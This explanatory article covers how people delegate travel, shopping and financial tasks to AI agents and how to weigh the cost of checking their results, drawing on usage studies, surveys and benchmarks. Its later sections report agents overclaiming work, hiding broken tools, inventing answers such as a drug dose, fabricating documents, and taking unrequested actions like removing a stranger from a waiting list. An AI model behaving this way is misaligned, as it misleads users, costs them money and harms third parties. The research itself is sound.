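# Trusting AI agents with personal and financial tasks, and checking their work

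## What personal agents do and what it means to check them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through several steps, using tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment account. A chatbot only answers the user's question, but an agent given the same request may open websites, fill in forms, delete emails and spend money before it responds. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes in its definition that an agent can change things in the outside world as well as fetch information from it. Personal agents are those that individuals use for their own affairs, such as travel, correspondence, household accounts and shopping. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser.

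Someone who hands over a task this way gets back work they did not see being done and has to decide whether to use it as is.

### A weekend trip, step by step

Suppose a user in Madrid asks for a weekend in Lisbon for two, leaving on Saturday morning and returning by Sunday night, for no more than €500 in total. The agent should book a hotel with free cancellation, name the flights to buy and write a plan for the two days. The result is correct only if it meets several requirements. The user stated some of them, such as the price limit. Others follow from the task and usually go unstated, such as putting both travelers on the same plane and booking the hotel for Saturday night.

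The agent then works in a loop with three phases, which Yang and colleagues describe as thinking, acting and observing. A language model works out the next step and issues a tool call, which is a short structured request such as a flight search with two cities, a date and a number of passengers. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns text or a screenshot, which the model uses to choose its next step. For Lisbon, the agent might search for flights, narrow the list to morning departures, open a few hotel pages, enter the travelers' names, press the confirm button and save the plan as a document. Along the way, it has to make assumptions about whatever the instruction left open. For example, "for two" could mean a couple or two colleagues, and the agent has to choose the number of beds when it books the hotel.

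When the agent finishes, it writes a report, such as "The hotel is booked," "The 9:10 flight is the cheapest that fits," or "The plan is attached." The trace is the record of the steps the agent took, kept as text, tool calls or screenshots.

Yang and colleagues include a real trace in their appendix. A user wanted a low-priced round trip from Boston to San Diego for a research conference, with direct late-night flights. The user gave no dates, so the agent first looked up when the conference would take place. It entered the cities and dates on a travel site, filtered for nonstop flights and then for late departures, and found few options. It then widened the travel dates without being asked and saw that overnight flights a day earlier were much cheaper. It selected the cheapest outbound flight, went on to the return leg and presented its recommendations. Leaving a day earlier may well suit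 the traveler, but it may also add a hotel night that cancels out the saving. The trace shows when the agent made that choice, whether or not the closing message mentions it.

A trace records only what the agent did and what came back to it. Whether the Lisbon hotel expects two guests on Saturday depends on the hotel's reservation system, which is the system of record, the place where the real state is held. For other tasks, the system of record is the airline's booking page, the bank statement or the sent-mail folder. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes this distinction in its engineering notes on testing agents. An agent may finish by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome that counts is whether the reservation exists in the database.

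### Documents, answers and actions

The Lisbon task produces three different things, and they leave the user in different positions.

The two-day plan is a document that the user can read in full before anyone acts on it, and a mistake in it does no harm until then. The advice to buy the 9:10 flight is an answer. The user sees the conclusion but little of the material behind it, and a mistake does harm when the user pays for the ticket. The hotel booking is an action already taken. By the time the user reads about it, the reservation exists and the card may have been charged, so a check can find a mistake but not prevent it. The user can then only cancel, if the hotel's terms allow it.

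In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) reached a similar division by looking at marketing. They reviewed 102 products sold as AI agents and sorted the advertised uses into creation (slides, documents, apps), insight (research and recommendations) and orchestration (operating other software for the user). These categories only roughly match documents, answers and actions. When they gave 31 people tasks to try, for example, holiday planning represented orchestration, although the participants wanted an itinerary. For checking, the product's label matters less than whether anything in the world has changed by the time the user looks.

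Product design can move a task from one of these positions to another. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the technical and safety features of agents on the market, ChatGPT Agent stops for approval before sensitive operations, while Comet proceeds on its own once the user has started it. When an agent asks for approval, it is giving an answer again instead of acting. For example, it proposes a hotel at a certain price, and the user still has to agree.

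### Trust, reliance and verification

Trust is an attitude, the user's expectation that the agent will do the task properly, while reliance is a behavior, such as buying the flight the agent named or sending the letter it drafted. One often occurs without the other. A person with twenty minutes to a deadline may rely on a spreadsheet they don't trust, and a person who trusts the agent completely may still check the bank statement out of habit.

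Verification means starting from the finished result and gathering evidence about whether it is right. For the Lisbon task, the user could check the airline's page for the chosen flight, the sum of the prices, and the reservation under the travelers' names. To repeat the task, the user would go back to the instruction and search for flights and hotels from scratch, ending up with a second plan. If the two plans differ, the user does not yet know which one is wrong. If they agree, but the same agent produced both, they may share the same misreading of "for two". The agent may have gone through sixty flights to find this one, but the user can check it by opening one page.

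How much work this saves depends on the claim. A single observation can settle a local claim, such as that the flight leaves at 9:10. The claim that it is the cheapest flight is global, because it concerns every flight the agent did not choose, and checking it thoroughly takes almost as much work as repeating the search. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes software as a field where AI output is comparatively easy to verify. Programmers can run code against a set of tests, but there is no equivalent for a personal task like planning a weekend in Lisbon.

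Stefano Puntoni, a marketing professor at Wharton, told The Indian Express that he expects people's reluctance to fade as they build "calibrated trust" through experience with agents. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the agent is on the task at hand. Experience can calibrate trust only if users discover the agent's errors. A user who never checks will find out on arrival that a hotel was not booked, but will never learn that the agent missed a cheaper flight. Shome and colleagues found that the products did little to help. One barrier their participants met was that agents presumed trust without first establishing credibility.

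### How a result can be wrong

Six kinds of error can turn up in the Lisbon weekend.

- A broken requirement: flights and hotel together come to €540, and the limit was €500.
- A false fact: the plan puts a museum on Sunday afternoon, and the museum closes at one o'clock on Sundays.
- An omission: the fare does not include a cabin bag, and the agent left that out.
- A bad assumption: the agent took the two travelers for a couple and booked one double bed.
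- An unrequested action: to clear Saturday morning, the agent moved a dentist's appointment in the user's calendar.
- A false report: the agent writes that the hotel is booked, but the payment failed and the hotel has no reservation.

That last example is a false success, where an agent says a task is done but the system of record shows it is not. An agent can also misreport the work it did. If it claims to have compared twelve hotels but its trace shows two, it is overclaiming, even if the hotel it chose is good.

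These kinds of error overlap, and a result can be badly wrong even when the agent's report of it is true. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* retells a New York Times story about Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a technology startup in San Francisco. He told an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and it got him one for $30,000, which he could not afford. The agent either made a bad assumption about price or broke a requirement he had not thought to state, and it certainly made a commitment he did not want. The head of the company that makes the agent told CBS News that such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions.

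Unrequested actions can also affect people who have nothing to do with the task. Bonk (2026), in *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, relays the story of an agent that took someone off a gym's waiting list after its user, an Australian man, asked it to help him move up the list for a class. The Indian Express adds that he had not authorized it to get him a place by any means necessary. The story comes from the user's own account. If it is accurate, checking his own booking would not have revealed the problem, because he had the place he had asked for and the harm was in someone else's entry.

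### What people delegate, and how far they trust agents

The Comet study by Yang and colleagues provides the most detailed public evidence on which tasks people give to agents. They had data on hundreds of millions of requests made between July 9 and October 22, 2025, and sorted the agentic requests of a random sample of 100,000 agent users by topic and task. A request counted as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted on an outside application such as email. Personal use made up 55 percent of these requests, professional use 30 percent and educational use 16 percent. The most common task was help with course exercises, at 9 percent, followed by summarizing research, editing documents and searching for products.

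Bookings and payments were rare. For each area, the table compares the share of requests that involved searching with the share that involved the final, committing step, such as making a booking or payment. A request can include both.

| Area | Searching | Committing step | Committing step as share of all agentic requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights and transport | 93.4% | booking: 9.5% | 0.26% |
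| Lodging | 92.9% | booking: 5.5% | 0.10% |
| Restaurants | 73.8% | booking: 25.0% | 0.09% |
| Services | 54.5% | purchase: 20.2% | 0.21% |
| Email | 49.1% | sending: 9.6% | 0.55% |
| Investments and banking | 28.8% | buying or selling stocks: 7.8% | 0.18% |

People who shop by hand also look at many flights for every one they buy, so these figures don't necessarily show that users distrust agents. Users also asked agents to take some actions with consequences. Completing job applications accounted for 2.3 percent of all agentic requests, several times the share of all travel bookings combined, and an application is hard to take back once it has been sent to an employer.

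The study has other limits. Comet was new, and its users were early adopters. An automated classifier assigned the labels, and on individual tasks it agreed with a human-checked sample 81 percent of the time. Five of the six authors work at Perplexity, which sells the product. The data are a year old and end the day before Perplexity began to roll out a stronger version of the agent. Most importantly, Yang and colleagues counted what people asked for but did not measure whether the agent got it right or whether anyone checked.

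Usage logs record reliance, so evidence about trust has to come from surveys, and many of the recent ones are from the payment company Visa. Visa (2026) published its Trust Index on September 9, based on a Harris Poll survey of 2,065 US consumers in late May. It found that 72 percent had used an AI assistant and 23 percent trusted generative AI to handle payments for them. The same release reports that 61 percent trusted Visa to handle such transactions. Visa sells payment services for agents, and its website presents the 23 and 61 percent figures side by side, as a gap that its technology closes. The 61 percent is best read as a measure of how people feel about a familiar brand. The 23 percent is less favorable to the business Visa is building, but it is consistent with what Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, has said. PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments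 Haven’t* quotes him as seeing adoption for shopping "but not yet for autonomous payments".

Trust also varies with the task. In the Canadian edition of the index, Visa reports that 40 percent would trust generative AI to draft a difficult text message, 37 percent to manage their calendar, 26 percent to buy things they regularly purchase, and 17 percent to choose stocks. Fewer than half would trust it even with a text message, which they can quickly read before sending. In an early 2026 survey of US consumers, summarized in The Paypers' *Visa B2AI report*, 58 percent were comfortable with AI comparing prices and 38 percent with AI completing a purchase on its own, while 60 percent would not let an agent spend any amount without prior approval. This caution is reasonable, since The Paypers reports that 22 models passed only 57.2 percent of the tests in Visa's own shopping benchmark.

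Visa's Japanese arm asked 4,120 people who use generative AI at least once a month what would make them comfortable with automatic purchases, according to Mynavi News' *【エージェンティック・コマース】オンラインの買い物、AIにどこまで委ねる?* (2026). They were asked to imagine an agent, a few years from now, that works reliably but may still cause an unneeded purchase or a loss. Half said they would need to check the details themselves. The other half preferred some arrangement for returns, support or compensation, which would shift part of the loss to someone else. People who want to check for themselves take back part of the work, and they gain little from the agent if checking takes as long as buying by hand.

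## When checking costs less than doing the task

Checking takes less time than doing the task when most of the work is searching for an answer. A sudoku may take half an hour to solve and a minute to check, because the solver tries many digits that lead nowhere while the checker only looks for repeats in each row, column and box. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on which tasks AI can learn, Wei (2025) cites sudoku as a task that is much easier to verify than to do. He also cites BrowseComp, a test for AI systems with questions that can take hundreds of websites to answer, though a direct search often shows whether a proposed answer meets the conditions.

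Some tasks take as much work to check as to do, or more. Wei points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. People disagree about how often checking is easier than doing the task. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* says the AI researcher Paul Christiano believes that verifying solutions is generally "easy", and traces most of its author's disagreements with him to that belief.

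How easy it is to check a piece of work depends on exactly what is being checked. Wei gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, but which he writes any layperson can quickly verify is working properly. A layperson can see that the page loads and the photos appear, but can't tell from a quick visit whether the site leaks private messages or breaks down when a million people log in.

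### Local and global claims

Suppose an agent plans a round trip by car with ten errands and reports that it is under 40 kilometers long. The user can check this by adding up the eleven legs. If the agent also says that no shorter route exists, adding up the legs isn't enough, because that claim is about all 1,814,400 different round trips. Software can rule out most of them without measuring each one, and for many maps it can prove which route is shortest. But no known type of proof stays short for every map as the number of stops grows.

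*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) compares solving a maze to NP-complete problems, which probably take exponentially long to solve but whose proposed solutions are quick to check. A line from the entrance to the exit that doesn't cross a wall proves that there is a way through, but if the line does cross a wall, another path may still exist.

Fok and Weld then change the question so that the maze has three exits and the AI has to say which is closest. A path to one exit is no longer enough to check the answer. They conjecture that drawing the shortest path to each exit would make the answer easy to check, because a person could compare the lengths. That works only if each path is the shortest to its exit, which again depends on all the paths the AI didn't draw.

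Most requests to a personal agent can produce either a claim that an option meets the user's conditions or a claim that it is the best one that does. To check "a hotel under $150", the user opens the booking page and reads the total for the right dates, with taxes. To confirm "the best hotel under $150", the user would have to compare every hotel in the city at that price, by a standard of "best" they may never have stated. A ten-minute search may refute the claim by finding a better hotel, but a search that finds none is little evidence that the claim is true.

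The user can often ask for a narrower claim instead, such as "the cheapest hotel on this site with free cancellation and a rating above 8." The user can check this in about a minute by setting the filters and sorting by price. The claim doesn't cover hotels that the site doesn't list, but the user knows which hotels the agent compared.

Email works a little differently. If the agent reports that five emails mention the lease, the user can open all five. Checking that no others do means covering the whole mailbox, but a mailbox is a closed collection that ordinary software can search in full. A search for "lease" can show that no other message contains the word, but it can miss messages about the lease, because the landlord may have written "the contract for the flat" or attached a scanned page. Someone preparing for a dispute with the landlord may care more about one missing email than about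 an irrelevant one among the five.

### Adding up the cost

Whether to delegate, and whether to check, depends on a few quantities that can all be expressed in minutes. Doing the task oneself costs T. Delegating it costs B for briefing the agent and C for checking the result. The result contains an error with probability p. The check catches a share d of the errors, each of which costs F to repair, and every error it misses causes a loss L. On average, delegating with a check costs

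B + C + p·d·F + p·(1 − d)·L

and delegating without one costs B + p·L.

The following figures are invented. The task takes 120 minutes by hand, the briefing 10 and the check 25. The agent gets it wrong 30 percent of the time, the check catches 80 percent of the errors, and a repair takes 20 minutes. Delegating with a check then costs 10 + 25 + 4.8 + 0.06·L, or 39.8 minutes plus 6 percent of the loss. The best choice changes with the size of the loss:

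| Loss from a missed error | Do it yourself | Delegate, no check | Delegate and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 120 | **28** | 43 |
| 600 minutes | 120 | 190 | **76** |
| 2,000 minutes | **120** | 610 | 160 |

Checking is worth the time only when L exceeds about 124 minutes. Delegating with a check is better than doing the task by hand as long as L stays below about 1,340 minutes (just over 22 hours), or roughly €450 for someone who values an hour at €20.

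Even a good check misses some errors. Out of 100 results, 70 are right and 30 are wrong. The check catches 24 of the wrong ones, so the user accepts the other 76 results, including six that are wrong. The residual error is therefore about 8 percent of accepted results. If the user repairs the 24 correctly, 6 percent of finished tasks contain an error. With a weaker check that catches only half of the errors, 15 of 85 accepted results would be wrong, or about 18 percent, and delegating would be worse than doing the task by hand once L passed about 550 minutes.

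The time the check takes matters just as much. If it took 100 minutes instead of 25, as it might for a claim that nothing better exists, delegating with a check would never be the best choice. The user would do better to accept the result unchecked for losses up to about 367 minutes, and to do the task by hand for larger losses.

With a loss of only 60 minutes, the user is right to skip the check even though three results in ten are wrong. Fok and Weld distinguish two standards for judging whether a person was right to accept an AI's advice. The "outcome-graded" standard requires the advice to have turned out correct, while the "strategy-graded" standard requires only that the AI was expected to do better than the person would. They prefer the strategy-graded standard because nobody can know the outcome in advance. The cost formula applies the same idea to checking and adds the size of the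 loss from an error.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes the check never raises a false alarm. If the check wrongly flagged one in ten correct results and each false alarm took 20 minutes to sort out, the average time would rise by only 1.4 minutes. A false alarm does more harm if the user cancels a ticket and can no longer rebook it at the same good fare.

It also assumes that people make no mistakes when they do the task themselves. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an independent researcher's preprint on measuring the time AI saves, reexamines an experiment in which management consultants did a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 15.5 percent got the answer wrong. Those who had GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 40 percent got it wrong. Lijo calculates that the tool was worth using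 only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to deal with later.

Counting the user's own errors can change the comparison. If the user in the invented example got the task wrong 10 percent of the time, with the same loss, doing it by hand would cost 120 + 0.1·L. Delegating with a check would then be cheaper at any L, because only 6 percent of the checked results end up wrong.

Finally, L is an average. The startup founder whose agent committed him to a $30,000 speaking slot in Davos could not have spread that loss over a hundred successful errands. Someone who couldn't absorb the worst outcome has reason to check even when checking isn't worthwhile on average.

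### How long checking takes in practice

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, measured something close to T and C for professional work. For the 220 tasks in its public subset, experts reported that the work took 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a finished piece took 109 minutes.

Patwardhan and colleagues then calculated what would happen if an expert tried the AI once, reviewed the result and did the task from scratch whenever the AI's version wasn't good enough. They counted it as good enough only when graders preferred it to a human expert's version. In the cost formula, they assumed that the review catches every error (d = 1), so L drops out, and that a repair takes as long as the whole task (F = T).

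| Model | Preferred to the expert's work | Speed of the model alone | Speed with review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times faster | 0.87 times (slower) |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times faster | 1.08 times faster |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times faster | 1.12 times faster |

These models are at least a year old. Work from newer ones should need less redoing, but it still needs review. Lijo points out that even an instant and perfect model could make this process at most 3.7 times faster, because 109 minutes of review would remain. In the invented example, the limit is 120 divided by 35, or about 3.4 times.

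These figures could err in either direction. The 109 minutes come from graders comparing pieces of work for a study, and someone reviewing work they had requested might be faster. The calculation also treats every piece that lost to the expert's as useless, although reviewers most often described GPT-5's losing pieces as acceptable but weaker. But reviewers rated roughly 3 percent of those losing pieces as catastrophic if used in real life, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the cost of such mistakes.

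### Deciding when to stop checking

C and d are fixed in the formula, but a longer check usually catches more errors. Lijo models checking as a search in which each further minute finds the same share of the remaining errors. On that assumption, if 25 minutes catch 80 percent of the errors in the invented example, 50 minutes would catch 96 percent. Checking stops being worthwhile when another minute is expected to save less than a minute of loss, which happens once the chance of a remaining error falls below κ/(L − F), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there.

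In the invented example, κ is about 15.5 minutes. With a loss of 600 minutes, the user should check for about 38 minutes, which leaves an error in 2.7 percent of results. If a better agent made errors only 10 percent of the time, the user should stop after about 20 minutes, and 2.7 percent of results would still contain an error. The better agent saves the user time but doesn't make the final results more reliable, unless it becomes so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. An easier check, with a smaller κ, would also reduce the errors.

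This result depends on the assumption about how people find errors, and Lijo reports that it does not hold for other patterns of search. Under all of these patterns, though, people who overestimate the agent check less and let more errors through, or at best do no worse. In his main model, with κ at 5 minutes, a user who thinks the agent is ten times more reliable than it is can lose about 33 minutes per task overall, while one who thinks it is ten times less reliable loses about 7.

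Lijo tested part of this on one of Anthropic's Claude models, which checked short financial briefs written by another AI. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so looking up all nine figures in a brief was worthwhile whenever more than 4.5 percent of briefs contained an error. The real rate was 30 percent. When the model was told this rate, no wrong figure got through. When it was told the rate was 3 percent, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The model mostly checked everything or nothing, rather than checking gradually more as the stated error rate rose, as the theory predicts. Lijo notes that the experiment provides no direct evidence about people.

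### Why explanations often don't help

Agents often explain their choices, but Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They were trying to account for puzzling results from experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice. In most of these experiments, explanations did not help people and AI together do better than either would alone, and some explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

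Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from these experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the advice. In 21 of the 24 cases where it didn't, people and AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. In the other three they did better, but showing only the AI's advice and its confidence worked too. In all five cases where the explanation allowed verification, the combination did better. Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves to account for results that were already known, so the pattern supports their theory but isn't an independent test of it.

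Fok and Weld give one example in which an AI's explanation lets a reader check its answer, and one in which it doesn't. In the first, an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopedia. Reading that sentence is enough to check the answer. In the second, an AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The review does contain that praise, but it ends by calling the film terrible. Fok and Weld describe such explanations as "plausible but wrong". An agent that recommends a hotel because guests praised the breakfast may be making the same mistake.

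An explanation can help users check an AI's answer even if it doesn't describe how the AI reached it. For example, a link to a hotel's cancellation terms is useful whether or not the agent read them before choosing the hotel.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people accept wrong advice because checking it takes effort. They argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they could gain from getting it right. In five studies, 731 participants had to find the true exit of a maze from four candidates, helped by a simulated AI whose suggestions were right 80 percent of the time. The researchers measured overreliance, which is how often people accepted the AI's suggestion when it was wrong.

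Highlighting the AI's path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but made no difference in small ones, because people could easily solve those themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a reduction in medium-sized mazes too but did not find one. Giving the path as a list of words such as "left, up, right" led to more overreliance than highlighting it. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance. The 15 people who saw a version that turned the path blue after it crossed a wall never accepted a wrong suggestion.

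These findings fit the cost formula. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the AI's path was easier to check and when a correct answer paid more. When they saw only the suggested exit, they accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, presumably because checking meant solving a harder maze. But the experiments were unusually favorable to explanations, because whenever the AI explained a wrong suggestion, the path it gave ran through a wall. An agent's reasons for choosing the wrong hotel may contain no visible flaw. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that a clearer display of an agent's work helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

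### Whether checking will get cheaper

Wei suggests preparing for the check before the work begins. An answer key makes a math problem trivial to check, and a good set of tests makes a program almost as easy to check. Before handing over a personal task, the user can write down the requirements, such as both names on the booking, Saturday night, and no more than €500 in total. This adds a few minutes to B and can save more than that in C.

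He also proposes a "verifier's law", which says that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. One of his conditions is that everyone agrees on what a good solution looks like, and people rarely agree on what makes a good weekend trip. If he is right, agents will improve fastest at tasks that are already easy to check, and the remaining errors will increasingly be in work that is hard to check.

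Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reach a similar conclusion from an economic model. Computing power keeps lowering the cost of getting work done by AI, while the cost of verifying that work depends on human time. They think AI first caught on for chat, images and short pieces of code because people can judge these in seconds. As agents take on longer tasks, they expect more people and companies to find it in their own interest to use unverified results.

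A choice that is rational for the user may be bad for others, because L in the formula is only the user's own loss. For example, one man's agent reportedly removed another person from a gym's waiting list. That person's loss would not have appeared in the man's calculation.

Other AI systems might do part of the checking. In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) predicts that documents will come with a checklist of points that several language models have confirmed, such as the accuracy of the factual claims. Catalini and colleagues warn that such checks can create false confidence, because AI systems may share blind spots. Such a checklist would lower C but make the result more reliable only if the models caught errors that the agent had missed.

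### What to check first

A result usually contains several claims, and the user rarely has time to check them all. A check saves p·d·(L − F) minutes on average, so it is worth doing when that is more than C. The table applies this rule to three claims from the Lisbon weekend, again with invented figures.

| Claim | Chance it is wrong | Share of errors the check catches | Saved per error caught | Average saving | Time to check |
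|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hotel has the reservation | 5% | 95% | 300 min | 14 min | 2 min |
| The museum is open on Sunday afternoon | 10% | 90% | 30 min | 3 min | 2 min |
| No cheaper flight fits | 30% | 50% | 60 min | 9 min | 60 min |

Checks should come first when they are quick and the loss from an error, multiplied by its chance, is high. The reservation is probably fine, but it should be checked first because a mistake would be expensive and looking it up takes two minutes. The claim about the flight is the most likely to be wrong, but checking it takes far more effort than it's worth.

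## What an agent's own report does and does not show

An agent's closing message is usually the first thing the user reads, and often the only thing. If it ends with "Done, and double-checked," the user learns that the agent has stopped and that it describes the task as complete. This is not strong evidence that the work is good, because an agent can write the same sentence just as easily after bad work.

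The value of an agent's statement that it checked its work depends on how often the statement follows correct results and how often it follows wrong ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent that gets 30 percent of tasks wrong writes "double-checked" after 98 percent of its correct results and 90 percent of its wrong ones. In 1,000 tasks, the user would read this 956 times, and 270 of those results would be wrong, so the statement lowers the chance of an error only from 30 percent to 28 percent. If the tasks are hotel bookings, the user could instead look for each booking on the hotel's own page. Suppose a matching booking appears there for 95 percent of correct results and 2 percent of wrong ones. Finding it would lower the chance of an error to below 1 percent.

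So it matters how agents report on work that went wrong or stayed unfinished.

### OverclaimBench

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents overclaim, meaning that they report work they haven't done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied a different problem, false success, by comparing agents' claims with the final state of the system.

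The OverclaimBench test has five scenarios in which an agent reviews a folder of 100 to 519 files and writes a one-page brief. Three involve code: a security audit of a billing service, a review of infrastructure settings, and a decision on whether to release a payments service. Two involve text: vetting a collection of mathematical proofs and turning a software team's backlog into a work plan. All the tasks were feasible, since the tools worked and each folder fit within the amount of text the models can take in at once. The agents were also told to report how they had scoped their review.

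Twelve models went through each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks. That made 1,140 runs.

Smyth and colleagues measured coverage from the trace. For each file, they listed the lines that appear in no other file in the scenario. They counted the file as opened if a tool returned at least one of those lines to the agent. Seeing only the file's name didn't count. The measure is generous to the agents, since one line is enough. An AI judge then compared the agent's final message and brief with the list of unopened files. It sorted the incomplete reviews by whether the agent claimed to have read everything, didn't mention the gap, or admitted it.

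The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of runs. In 80.4 percent of these incomplete runs, the agent misled the user, either by claiming a complete review (52.8 percent) or by not mentioning the unopened files (27.5 percent). The last three columns of the table show shares of the incomplete runs, rounded to whole numbers.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed a complete review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
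|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
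| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |

Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim. It usually failed to mention the gap, which is hardly better for the user because there is no false sentence to check.

Each folder also contained one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Runs that opened every file missed 32.4 percent of the defects, while runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent. Unread material explains most of the difference. Agents reported a defect 83.2 percent of the time when they had read all the evidence for it, and 1.8 percent of the time otherwise. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more defects (76.8 percent), so an admission is not a sign of good work, though it lets the user know that the review is unfinished.

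An agent's claim to have double-checked a file can be false even if it opened the file. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a proof with a faulty step and asked it to sign off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the step in its correct form, didn't mention the change, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. Smyth and colleagues suggest the model may have recognized a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the one in the file. Similarly, an agent that knows the usual hotel cancellation terms could report those instead of checking the terms of a particular booking.

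When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate parts of the review to other agents, the average share of files opened rose from 86.9 to 97.3 percent. But among reviews that were still incomplete, the share that misled the user also rose, from 80.7 percent when the model worked alone to 93.8 percent when it delegated.

### From file reviews to personal tasks

A user can't infer from these rates how often an agent will misreport a hotel booking. Smyth and colleagues designed the scenarios to require thoroughness, partly because simpler folders did not reliably produce overclaiming. They warn against applying the figures to all agent tasks. Booking one hotel may involve only a few pages, so the agent has less tedious work to skip.

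The results carry over best to requests to go through a whole set of records, such as every email about a lease, every receipt for a tax return or every charge on a card. These records can easily be as long as the test material. The smallest folder had 2,253 lines, and a household that makes 50 card payments a month would fill that many lines in under four years, at one line per payment. The answer to such a request is often a global claim, such as "there are no other charges from this company," which is worth little if the agent skipped some statements.

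Comparison shopping falls in between. The trace can show how many hotels an agent compared. But the hotels in Lisbon aren't all in one folder, so neither the user nor the agent can easily say what a complete review would cover.

### When a tool breaks or a file is missing

The OverclaimBench agents could have finished their work. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, made tasks impossible to complete as instructed and looked at whether agents said so. They gave 11 models 200 tasks in areas such as medicine, law and economics, each with an ordinary obstacle. On average, the agents responded as follows:

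- When the tool for reading a file was broken, they did not report the problem in 62.5 percent of cases.
- When the file opened but lacked the answer, they gave a definite answer anyway in 76.4 percent.
- When the file was unreadable but a similarly named one sat beside it, they used the other file without saying so in 53.6 percent.
- When the user asked for a document that does not exist online, they did not report this in 60.7 percent. In 45 percent, they wrote a document themselves and passed it off as the download.

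In one medical task, an agent could not find the dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner, but still gave a specific number with a plausible explanation. A user who reads only the report can't distinguish that number from one the agent had found.

Guo and colleagues call this behavior deception, which they define as any case in which the report makes the task look more successful than the trace does, whether or not the agent intends to deceive. They suggest two likely causes: training rewards answers that look helpful and complete, and a tool's error message is only a short piece of text that the agent can treat as a minor glitch.

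The wording of the request made a large difference for the three models examined further. When the task required a fixed answer format, such as multiple choice, the models hid the problem in 87.5 to 95 percent of cases. Without that requirement, they hid it in 47.5 to 72.5 percent. In another comparison, telling the models not to guess and to report anything unusual reduced concealment from 64–83 percent to 25–50 percent. A user can easily add a similar instruction, such as "if you can't find it, say so," but an agent that reports no problem may still have had one.

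These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Even among these models, GPT-5 never concealed that a document didn't exist. Guo and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI trained it against deception. But it didn't report a broken reading tool in 62.5 percent of cases, so an agent that is honest about one kind of failure may hide another.

### What developers report and what they ask for

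Developers know about the problem. With a new model, they usually publish a system card, which describes their tests and the faults they found. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models score "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among coding misbehaviors. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from other agents without verifying them. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a secondhand summary of a June 2026 card, describes 886 sessions of real use inside Anthropic. It says that Claude Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

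The cards don't show steady improvement from one model to the next. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a blog commentary on that model's card, thezvi found honesty much improved, "especially agentic honesty". But on September 1, 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". That finding concerns a different kind of dishonesty, in which the model follows instructions to state things it knows are false.

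OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released the same month, was significantly less likely to make unauthorized transactions or lose data in the company's tests of browsing and office work. This is progress, but an agent that acts more carefully may still misreport what it did.

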